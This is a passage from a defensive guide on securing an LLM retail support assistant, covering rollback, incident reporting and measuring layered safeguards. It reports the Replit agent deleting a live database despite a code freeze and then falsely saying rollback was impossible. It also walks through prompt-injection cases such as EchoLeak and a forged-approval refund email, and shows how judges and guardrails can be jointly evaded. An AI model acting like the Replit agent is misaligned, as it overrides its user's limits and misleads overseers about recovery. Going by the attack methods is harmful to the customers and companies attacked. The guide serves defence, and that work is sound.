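| System prompt, policy and tool definitions | Reinstall the approved versions and compare them with what was running |
| Credentials | Issue new ones, and never bring old ones back from a backup |
| Refunds, letters and other actions | Compare the retailer's records with those of its payment and email providers |

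### What the retailer can't roll back

Rolling back means returning data to an earlier saved state. It works only for things the retailer controls. For everything else, the retailer has to compensate, which means taking a new action that makes up for the old one as far as possible.

| What the assistant did | Can the retailer roll it back? | What else it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Changed an address in the database | Yes | Redirect any parcel already on its way |
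| Put a refund in the queue | Yes, until it leaves | Nothing more is necessary |
| Paid a refund | No | Ask for the money back, or accept the loss |
| Sent a customer a scam | No | Warn the customer and cover any loss |
| Sent a stranger a neighbour's address | No | Tell the neighbour |

Rolling back too much data can cause further losses. If an attack starts at 15:00 and staff restore the whole order database from a midnight backup, they lose the day's genuine orders and the records of refunds paid since midnight. If the customer with the cracked kettle was refunded £34.99 at 10:00, the restored record shows no refund, and the policy would allow another one.

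Staff should correct individual rows where they can. If they have to restore the whole database, they should import the missing refunds from the payment provider before the assistant starts again.

### The Replit deletion

Replit is a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing it when the agent deleted his live database. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports the loss of records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

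Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. But the agent could still change the live database, so the freeze depended on the model following an instruction.

The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that a rollback was impossible. He tried it anyway and it worked, according to his posts in LatestLY. Accounts differ on how the data was recovered. Fortune (2025) writes that he recovered it manually, while SFist (2025) reports Replit's confirmation that it came from a backup. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account. During an incident, staff should check the backups themselves instead of asking the agent whether they work.

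Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced better rollback, a planning-only mode, and automatic separation of the development database, where users experiment, from the production database, which contains live data. The separation was in beta when Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described it. Replit now says its agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. Publishing the app still applies changes in the development database's structure to the production database. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy, and waits for the user's approval.

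This is much stronger protection than the freeze, because no prompt can restore the missing permission. The approval step is weaker, since a hurried user could still approve a change that deletes a column.

Users can also restore the production database to any second in the past seven days by default, and look at the old data before they commit. However, Replit warns that restoring this database doesn't change the app's code, and rolling back the code doesn't change production data. A user who wants code and data from the same moment has to restore each one and publish again.

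### Correct restores that leave an agent insecure

Such mismatches can be a security problem even when every saved file comes back perfectly. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, a study from August, examined agents that save checkpoints, which are copies of their state, and return to one after a failure. The agent then resumes from a mixture:

resumed state = saved parts from the checkpoint + unsaved parts from some other time + the outside world as it is now

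These pieces may never have existed together. The study describes five ways this can go wrong.

| Failure | Example | Share of test runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves something out | The record that a file passed its check comes back, but with an older, unchecked file | 67.2% |
| The saved parts come from different moments | The agent's history shows that the tests passed, but the code is from before the repair | 28.2% |
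| The outside world has changed | A saved mailing list includes someone who has since left the company | 11.4% |
| A repeated step gives a different result | A random test misses a defect that it found the first time | 67.7% |
| An action outlasts its record | A payment has gone out, but the agent has no record of it | 2.3% |

To get these figures, Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five agent frameworks (1,735 runs in total). Most tasks involved a terminal or a database. They then restored a random checkpoint from each run with the framework's own rollback feature. A group of LLM agents had listed the likely failures beforehand, and another agent checked which ones occurred. People inspected the findings and judged 98.7% of them correct.

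The study counted data as security-relevant if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome, so the percentages include many ordinary reliability problems and aren't attack success rates. But attackers can exploit at least some of these failures. The researchers built attacks on 30 findings they had picked, assuming that the agent had loaded an attacker's instructions, and all 30 worked. They also built three more detailed attacks, which got malware past a security check, forwarded someone's email, and made two payments on one approval. None of the attacks required tampering with a checkpoint.

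Saving more state prevents only some of these failures. E2B, one of the frameworks, saves the whole sandbox, including running programs, and had neither of the first two failures. But repeated steps still gave different results in about half of its runs, and the outside world had changed in 16%.

For a retailer, the 2.3% is misleadingly low, because few of the benchmark tasks did anything outside the test environment. The researchers therefore built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the record of it. When the action came first, 90 of the 96 failed after recovery, and the agent tends to pay twice. When the record came first, 93 failed, and the agent tends to skip a payment that never happened. Swapping the order of the two steps therefore won't solve the problem. Interrupting every workflow at the worst possible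 moment is bound to produce high failure rates, so these don't measure how often the problem arises in practice.

Preventing duplicate payments has to involve the payment provider. Many providers accept an idempotency key, a unique code that identifies a request so that repeating it doesn't cause a second payment. AI Engineer (2025) gives the example of a workflow that charges a customer and then fails to send the receipt. On restart, the workflow can skip the charge if it saved a record of the payment. If that record is lost, only a check on the payment side can prevent a second charge.

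For the kettle, the retailer could build the key from the ticket number and order 48213. The key must stay the same after a rollback, because the provider would treat a new random key as a new request. Providers may also discard keys after a while, so staff should check older jobs against the provider's records.

In the runs, Wu and colleagues also found 1,357 vague references to outside conditions, such as "now" and "current state". The meaning of these references can change after a rollback, so a saved job should contain the actual date and order number, not "yesterday's order".

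### When to reopen refunds

NIST, NSA and CISA include checking and tightening containment before a restart among their ten practices. For the support assistant, the retailer could require all of the following:

1. Staff know how the false refunds happened and have closed that route.
2. The old credentials no longer work, including any that a backup might bring back.
3. Staff have rebuilt the summaries and indexes, and a search for the hostile text finds nothing.
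4. The retailer's refund records match the payment provider's.
5. Staff have cancelled or rechecked every job and approval from before the rollback.
6. The alarm and the stop switch have passed a new test.
7. A named manager has approved the restart.

The fifth condition is easy to overlook. An approval given before the incident may be for a refund that has already gone out, so the software should ask for approval again.

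How much testing the first condition needs depends on the repair. A rule in ordinary code may need only one test for each case. If the repair depends on a model recognising the attack, a few clean runs are weak evidence that it works. Testers need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, an attack that still succeeds once in 100 attempts.

Even then, the retailer should bring the assistant back in stages. On the first day it could look up orders and send letters while staff approve every refund. On the second day the retailer could allow automatic refunds up to £1,000 an hour instead of the usual £10,000, to limit its losses if the team missed something.

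### Who must be told, and by when

The retailer may have to notify an authority long before recovery is complete. Four of the main laws apply as follows in December 2026.

| Law | Who has to report | First deadline | Does it cover the retailer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Any organisation that decides how to use people's data | 72 hours after it becomes aware of a breach | Yes |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | 24 hours after it becomes aware of a significant incident | Usually not, if it sells only its own goods |
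| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | At most 15 days after it becomes aware of a serious incident | Not for a refund assistant |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after it discovers a critical safety incident | No |

Almost every company with an LLM application has to plan for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A personal-data breach includes the loss or alteration of data as well as its disclosure, so a deletion like Replit's could count even if a backup exists. The organisation must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay. Britain has its own version of the law with the same 72-hour limit, and a British shop that sells to customers in the EU may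 have to follow both.

A false refund that exposes nobody's data doesn't normally trigger these duties. If the assistant emails a neighbour's address to a stranger, the retailer must assess the breach and keep a record of it, even if it decides not to report it. It can report before it finishes investigating, because the law allows it to send details in stages. The European Commission has proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring companies to report only high-risk breaches, but companies should work to 72 hours until a change becomes law.

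NIS2 is an EU directive on cybersecurity that member states implement through their own laws. After the 24-hour warning, an organisation has to send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. The listed sectors include energy, health and online marketplaces. A shop that sells only its own goods isn't normally a marketplace, but could become one if it lets other traders sell on its site. For marketplaces, EU rules count an incident as significant if it could cause a direct loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

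The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents such as deaths, serious damage to property and violations of fundamental rights. The time limit for reporting falls to ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The high-risk list includes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A refund assistant isn't on it, but a retailer that builds an assistant to decide who may pay in instalments could become the provider of a high-risk system. If the retailer only uses another company's high-risk system, it has to tell the provider about a serious incident immediately. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for listed uses until December 2027, so a company with such a system should check which date applies to it.

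SB 53 covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, far beyond anything a retailer does. These companies must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Using a frontier company's model through its API doesn't make the retailer a frontier developer.

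### What injured outsiders get

Official guidance is written mostly for whoever runs the AI system. In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) complains that the October guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to open a channel for reports from affected outsiders and to coordinate with them after an incident. But the guidance is voluntary and its stated aim is to help the companies that build these systems, so an outsider can't use it to demand an answer.

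If another company's agent escaped from a test and copied a retailer's customer records, the retailer would have 72 hours to report its own personal-data breach. Much of the evidence would be in the other company's logs, and the guidance wouldn't oblige that company to hand them over in time. The complaint is therefore fair, at least about what the guidance can guarantee.

Under the GDPR, people can claim compensation for damage from a violation, but a company has to tell them about a breach only if the risk to them is high. Under SB 53, reports go to the state, not to the people harmed.

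The retailer can set itself a higher standard. If its assistant sent someone's address to a stranger, it should tell that person what was sent, when, and to whom, as far as the law allows, and name an employee they can contact. It should repay customers who lost money to a scam sent from its real address, without making them prove how the assistant works. It should also apologise to honest customers whose refunds were held in a frozen queue and tell them when they will be paid.

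### AIR: from an incident to a new rule

After an incident, the retailer also has to prevent the next one. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), first released in February, automates the whole sequence for a single agent. A developer first writes a rule with three parts: the tool that triggers it, a description of the incident, and instructions for repairing the damage.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to report on a computer's configuration and copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder.

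1. **Detection.** The agent has just used the tool that runs Python code, which triggers the rule. The agent then checks whether a sensitive file is now in an unprotected folder.
2. **Containment.** It deletes the copied file.
3. **Recovery.** It checks that no other sensitive files are in the folder, then ends the original task.
4. **A new guardrail.** It writes a rule that blocks any plan to copy files from system folders into users' folders. From then on, AIR checks the agent's plans against this rule before any tool runs.

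Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 on an agent that writes code, one that acts in a simulated home, and one that uses a web browser. AIR detected more than 90% of incidents, and its success rates for repair and for preventing a repeat also exceeded 90%. Without the instructions for repair, the success rate fell from 92.3% to 81.0% in the simulated home and from 97.7% to 76.6% in the browser.

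In another test, the researchers ran the same sample of tasks three times and kept the new guardrails between rounds.

| Agent | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 100 tasks | 54 | 6 | 0 |
| Simulated home, 100 tasks | 67 | 5 | 2 |
| Browser, 50 tasks | 8 | 1 | 0 |

These drops are impressive, and AIR needed only 6 to 11 guardrail rules per agent. But repeating the same tasks mainly shows that AIR can prevent incidents it has already encountered, not how its rules would perform against an attacker who rewrites the attack to avoid them.

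A rule's wording determines how much it covers. When an LLM also wrote the detection rules, some were too narrow. A rule against putting a metal fork in a microwave misses other dangerous objects, while a vague warning about microwaves and fire can cause false alarms. Some repairs were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file.

Many real incidents cause damage that can't be undone. For the code agent, Xiao and colleagues didn't measure repair in 18 of the 25 categories because the damage was irreversible, as when the agent posted a sensitive file online. AIR detects an incident only after the action, so it would detect a false refund after the money had been sent.

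AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, but this is limited evidence. The browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 safe tasks, and zero alarms on the other 50 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 6%. Safe tasks also took 40% to 44% longer with AIR. Because the agent checks its own actions, an injection that misled it once may also affect the check. The retailer could use AIR to suggest new rules, with a person reviewing each one, but should leave refund decisions to the monitor.

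### Four fixes for one refund fraud

Suppose supervisors want to approve some large refunds in advance, so the developers add a field called `approved_by` to the form that the quarantined model fills in. They also change one line of the refund policy:

```
ask staff if amount > £50 and form.approved_by is blank
```

A customer buys a £180 coffee machine, keeps it, and emails that it arrived broken and that a supervisor called Dana Reed has approved the refund. The model copies the name into the form's approval field, the software skips the staff check, and the customer gets £180. The model copied the email accurately, but the system should not have accepted an approval from a customer's email.

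| Fix | What it stops | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| New guardrail rule: flag emails that mention a supervisor's approval | The same email and close copies | "Head office has already cleared this" |
| Tighter schema: accept only the names of the six real supervisors | Invented names | A real name, perhaps from an old letter |
| Removed permission: send every refund above £50 to staff | Every large automatic refund, whatever the email says | False claims of £50 or less |
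| Changed design: take approvals only from a staff system with its own sign-in | Every approval invented in an email | A stolen supervisor's account, or a lie about the machine |

The first two fixes stop only this attack and some of its variants, while the other two stop every attack in which a customer's text supplies the approval. Removing the permission makes staff recheck refunds that a supervisor has already approved. The changed design avoids this extra work but takes longer to build. It has to tie each approval to one order and one amount, and the developers should delete the old field so that nobody relies on it later.

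The retailer should remove the permission on the first day, since editing one line of the policy takes no longer than writing a guardrail rule. It can then build the new approval system without hurry. The guardrail rule is still useful as an alarm, because anyone who tries the trick again is probably dishonest. The rule should have an expiry date, or the retailer will eventually have hundreds of rules that nobody can explain.

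The same mistake may exist elsewhere in the application. Developers should list every field that the model fills in and ask what would happen if a stranger chose its value. For instance, a field called `returned` might let a customer skip the check on whether the goods came back.

To keep the fix in place, the retailer should remove any personal data from the fraudulent email and make it a permanent test. Before each release, the test sends the email to a test copy of the assistant and checks that no automatic refund follows. A second test bypasses the model, submits a form with an `approved_by` field and checks that the software rejects the form. If a developer later adds the field again, the second test will fail before the change reaches customers.

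## Measuring what each layer adds

Every protection costs the retailer money, slows down replies or turns away some honest customers. To decide which ones to use, the retailer has to estimate how much each one reduces its losses, both alone and alongside the others.

### A simple model of loss

A rough estimate needs only four numbers:

expected loss = attempts per day × chance of success × loss per success × days until containment

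Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a day to get a false refund and 1% of them succeed. The assistant can't refund more than £50 without asking staff, and staff contain the attack after three days. The expected loss is

100 × 0.01 × £50 × 3 = £150

With a limit of £5,000 instead of £50, the loss would be £15,000. If the attack also went unnoticed for 30 days, the loss would be £150,000. The attackers' skill and the model's vulnerability are the same in each case.

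| Factor | What lowers it in the support assistant |
|---|---|
| Attempts per day | Sign-in and rate limits |
| Chance of success | A robust model, guardrails, validation and the refund policy |
| Loss per success | The refund limit and narrow permissions |
| Days until containment | Logs, alarms, a stop switch and practised staff |

An attack succeeds only if it misleads the model and the system then carries out the harmful action. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) recorded these two steps separately. In one setup, the model complied with every attack, but the agent software blocked every resulting action. Guardrails and model training mostly affect whether the model is misled, while a reference monitor affects whether the system carries out the action.

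The formula assumes that attackers keep trying at the same rate with the same chance of success, that every success costs the full limit, and that the retailer recovers nothing. The constant chance of success is the least realistic assumption, because an attacker who finds an email that works will send it again. If 100 copies a day arrive from different accounts and all of them work, the retailer loses £15,000 over three days even with the £50 limit.

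The result is also only an average. The refund policy allows up to £10,000 of automatic refunds an hour, so the retailer could lose up to £720,000 in three days. It should calculate this worst case as well as the average, and lower the hourly cap if it couldn't survive that loss. For stolen addresses, which have no obvious price, it can count affected customers instead of pounds.

### What repetition does

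If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At the rate the retailer is attacked, a model that resists 99% of attacks will therefore probably fail at least once within a day.

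Real success rates tend to rise more slowly than this. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for one attempt and for fifteen. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model on a different test by Gray Swan.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
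|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |

The likely reason is that these rates are averages over many situations. If attacks on a model never work in one situation but often work in another, repeated attempts will soon succeed, but only in the second. A retailer can't tell from the average which situation its assistant resembles. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li found similar overall rates for Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one of their 21 scenarios attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4.

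Attackers also learn from their failures. In the same benchmark, an LLM attacker could read the defender's replies and change its approach over fifteen rounds. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded in the first round, and between 8.3% and 19.0% within fifteen. Some of that increase comes from repetition, since fifteen independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would produce at least one success 14% of the time. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone.

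The retailer should therefore ask suppliers for attack success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, measured in a setting like its own, when choosing a model. Not all suppliers publish them. VentureBeat compared four companies' safety documents for models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found that only Anthropic showed how the rate rises with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score on known attacks.

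### When failure rates multiply

Multiplying two layers' failure rates gives their combined failure rate only if the layers fail independently, meaning an attack that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", but two other studies have measured it.

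Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that check the same input:

joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the layers' separate failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If ρ is 0, the second term disappears and the combined failure rate is p₁p₂. If the two rates are equal and ρ is 1, both layers miss exactly the same attacks, so the second layer adds nothing.

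Yang (2026) measured what each layer adds in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using 560 actions that a check should block, such as deleting a production database. The checks were LLM judges and a layer of 174 text-matching rules.

| Pair | Missed separately | Predicted together | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two LLM judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and an LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

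The two judges' result corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43. Together they let through nearly five times as many dangerous actions as multiplying their individual miss rates predicts, probably because some actions are hard for any LLM to judge. Using judges from different companies hardly helped. The rules were less accurate than the second judge, but combining them with the first judge worked better because their mistakes were different from the first judge's.

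A layer's accuracy on its own is a poor measure of how much it adds to a combination. Yang added rules for cloud services, which reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth. But the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed, so the combined system was no safer.

These measurements didn't involve an attacker who adapts, and Yang doesn't claim to have proved that rules and judges are independent. The rules missed 52.9% of one set of actions that they weren't designed for. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) lists as an open question whether the protections around agents fail independently enough to give real assurance.

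Multiplying the layers' failure rates is much less reliable against an adaptive attacker, because the measured rates are averages over typical attacks. If he tests emails on private copies of both the guardrail and the model, he can send only those that fool both. For those emails, the joint failure rate may be close to 100%, even if both averages are low. A limit in the payment software doesn't have this weakness.

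Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around a small, old model, adapting the attack to each one. A guard classifier cut attack success from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six made no clear difference. The classifier let through 19% of a second kind of attack, which used a thirtieth of the search effort. The full set of safeguards refused 83% of a sample of harmless requests that safeguards often mistake for harmful ones, compared with the 60% expected from the rates measured separately.

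### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe in *EchoLeak* how one email from outside a company could make Copilot send out internal data without the employee clicking on anything. Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which deployed a fix on its own servers in May. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer.

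Three protections failed in turn. A classifier was supposed to detect injected instructions, but the email read like an ordinary business request to a colleague. A filter was supposed to remove outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed some ways of writing them. Finally, the browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service was another confused deputy and fetched content from other addresses on request.

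Using different kinds of layers protects much better against accidental failures than against a patient attacker. The three layers worked in quite different ways, so their accidental failures might well have been independent, but the researchers could study each layer, find a gap in it and combine all three gaps in a single email.

The flaw was serious because Copilot put a stranger's email into the same prompt as the employee's confidential material. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping the two apart, improving filters and tightening limits on outgoing traffic. In the loss formula, better filters lower the chance that an attack succeeds, while separation also lowers the loss from each successful attack, because the model has less confidential material to leak.

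### The separation-of-duties study

Separation of duties is the accounting principle that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive payment. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, September 2026) applies it to agents that run commands on a computer. A planner proposes an action, a policy gate permits or refuses it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor reviews the records. The gate is ordinary software, and each approval works only once and only for the exact file the gate checked.

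Jing tested versions of the system with different protections on 117 disguised attacks, such as a forbidden deletion written in an unusual form.

| Version | Attack success |
|---|---|
| The agent acts directly | 98.3% |
| Rules check the text of each command | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

Most of the overall drop came before Jing added the sandbox, but the sandbox then stopped three quarters of the attacks that remained. Without the third row, a reader might have attributed the entire improvement to the four roles. How much a layer adds also depends on which layers are already there. If Jing had added the sandbox first, it might have stopped many of the same attacks as the gate, leaving fewer for the gate to stop.

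The safest version also wrongly refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%. The gate allowed all six, but the sandbox blocked them because its rules, unlike the gate's, didn't permit work in a temporary folder. Each layer followed its own rules, so testing them separately could easily have missed the mismatch.

Testing uncovered four defects that no design review had found:

- An approval covered the description of an action but not the file, so an agent could get approval and then swap the file.
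- An agent could use the same approval twice.
- A programming error made the gate refuse every request of two kinds, which looked like strictness.
- When several programs wrote to the log at once, some records disappeared (almost 10% with two programs and 31% with eight).

The last two would be easy to miss in a security test, because neither lets an additional attack through.

Jing, the study's only author, used one Windows computer, and the 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks in the real sandbox, 5 succeeded, or 7.6%. The simulation had also predicted five successes among those 66, but they were five different attacks, so the close agreement is misleading. A direct comparison on 88 attacks is better evidence for the sandbox, because switching it off allowed 45 more to run. The exact percentages may not carry over to other systems, but the defects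 are typical of what a builder should look for.

### How many refusals are the guardrail's own

When an application refuses a harmful request, either the guardrail blocked it or the model itself refused. Published safety figures usually add the two. In August, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated them in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. The guardrail replaces the model's answer with a fixed message, so they could search for that message to count the guardrail's blocks and attribute the remaining refusals to the model.

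Researchers ran the same text-only guardrail in front of two models that can also read images. The share of refusals that came from the guardrail depended on what text it received.

| What the guardrail read | Its share of the refusals |
|---|---|
| A harmless line of text, with the harmful request in an image | 0% |
| The disguised request that the attacker sent | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 99% |

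The case in the last row can't happen in a real application, because the attacker doesn't supply a plain version. It can happen in a benchmark if the test software gives the guardrail the wrong text field. A results table might use the same wording for all three tests.

The first row matters to a retailer whose customers send photos. In a related test, an application with a text-only guardrail refused 91 of 100 harmful requests sent as images, and one whose guardrail could read images refused all 100. The text-only guardrail blocked none of the 91, which the model itself refused. A retailer with a text-only guardrail would therefore lose most of that protection if it switched to a less cautious model, even with the guardrail still running.

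Zhang and colleagues measured which layer produced each refusal, not how much harm the guardrail prevented. The guardrail may block many requests that the model would have refused anyway, in which case removing it would change little. To find out, the retailer has to run the same attacks without the guardrail. In such a comparison, the guardrail lowered attack success by 9 to 20 percentage points for the disguised requests and appeared to lower it by 38 to 59 points for the plain ones.

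### Testing the combined system

The retailer can measure its own layers on a test copy of the assistant with invented customers and no real money.

1. Collect attacks and several hundred ordinary requests, and write down what counts as a successful attack.
2. Run each layer alone, and run the model with no protection.
3. Run the whole system, then remove one layer at a time.
4. Let testers adapt their attacks to each version.
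5. For every version, record how many legitimate requests it completes, how long they take and what they cost.
6. Time a containment drill.

In the first step, the retailer has to decide how to count cases that the assistant passes to staff. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if a request for human review counted as a catch, and 9.8% if it didn't. Switching between these counts reversed five of the study's conclusions. The retailer should count a review as a catch only if staff have time to do it.

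"Removing" a layer can also mean different things. If the retailer switches off the guardrail, the software might let every email through, or it might treat the missing verdict as a failure and send every email to staff. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) switched off a classifier near the end of a chain of checks, which changed between 12 and 674 of 25,000 decisions, depending on how they defined "off". They recommend a second test that keeps the layer running but makes it always give the same verdict. That test showed that the classifier could change at most 152 decisions, because earlier layers had already settled most cases and later rules ignored most of its "harmless" verdicts. Replacing it with a much better classifier changed only 16 decisions, so a retailer in that position would gain little from paying for the upgrade.

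Fixed attacks are no longer enough for the fourth step. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have "saturated" the common robustness tests, so OpenAI trained a model to search for new attacks. The retailer can combine an automated attacker with a few people who know how the assistant works and have several days to try. Testers should also repeat each attack, because models often change their answer. Jing ran each case five times on three models, with randomness set as low as possible, and all five answers matched in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

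The fifth step exposes protections that work by refusing almost everything. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests on Google's Gemini models, the setup with the best safety figure refused between 74% and 100% of harmless requests. Delay is easier to report layer by layer. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), signing a message took 3 milliseconds and cleaning it took 12, so a job with 15 messages took 225 milliseconds (4.7%) longer, a delay nobody would notice with email.

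The retailer can then put the results into the loss formula. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) proposes a table that shows each layer's effect on each safety measure, since one layer may help with one measure and do nothing for another. With invented results and 100 attempts a day, such a table might begin like this:

| Version | Successes in 1,000 attempts | Loss per success | Days until containment | Expected loss |
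|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 10 | £50 | 3 | £150 |
| No guardrail | 20 | £50 | 3 | £300 |
| No refund limit | 10 | £5,000 | 3 | £15,000 |
| No alarm | 10 | £50 | 30 | £1,500 |

The refund limit and the alarm don't stop any attack from succeeding, but in this example removing either one costs the retailer far more. A test that reported only the success rate would therefore make the guardrail look like the only useful layer of the three.

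Small differences between the rows may be due to chance. If 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. Even after many failed attempts, a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed, as Willison (2026) pointed out about an experiment in which 6,000 injection attempts failed.

### Where to spend first

Chu proposes a minimum set of protections for agents in production: a safety-trained model with filters on tool output, controls on memory, sandboxed tools, authenticated connections between components, full logs, and human review of anything irreversible. A small company may not be able to afford all of these at once, and the best order to add them in depends on which factor in the loss formula is largest.

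A plain chatbot that answers questions about opening hours and kettles has no tools or private data, so a reference monitor would have almost nothing to check. The harm comes from what the chatbot writes, so the retailer should spend first on a good model, accurate help articles and a guardrail on replies. Rate limits are worth adding early because they are cheap and stop strangers from running up the model bill. False promises deserve more testing than rude replies, since Air Canada had to pay a customer over a false promise its chatbot made.

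When an assistant searches internal documents, as Copilot does, a single successful attack can leak everything the employee is allowed to open. Spending should go first to narrowing what each search can reach, keeping outside emails away from confidential files, and blocking images and links that could carry data out. Guardrails come after these controls. Faster containment helps less here than it does with refunds, because a leak can be complete within seconds and can't be reversed. A quick response protects only the documents that haven't leaked yet.

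An agent that can make payments or delete data needs hard limits first. For payments, these are a maximum amount, an hourly cap and a check on who owns the order. For deletions, they are a waiting period and backups that the agent can't touch. The alarm, the stop switch and a practised runbook come next, because they determine how many days of losses the retailer suffers. A better guardrail or a more elaborate design such as CaMeL can follow if the tests show it would still save more than it costs.

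Willison advises against deploying any system in which a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage. A £34.99 refund is, strictly speaking, irreversible, but the retailer can absorb the loss, so a low refund limit is a reasonable substitute for a ban. Limiting the number of account deletions isn't enough, because even one mistaken deletion is serious. If the retailer can't provide a waiting period and reliable backups, the assistant should only prepare the deletion and leave staff to carry it out.
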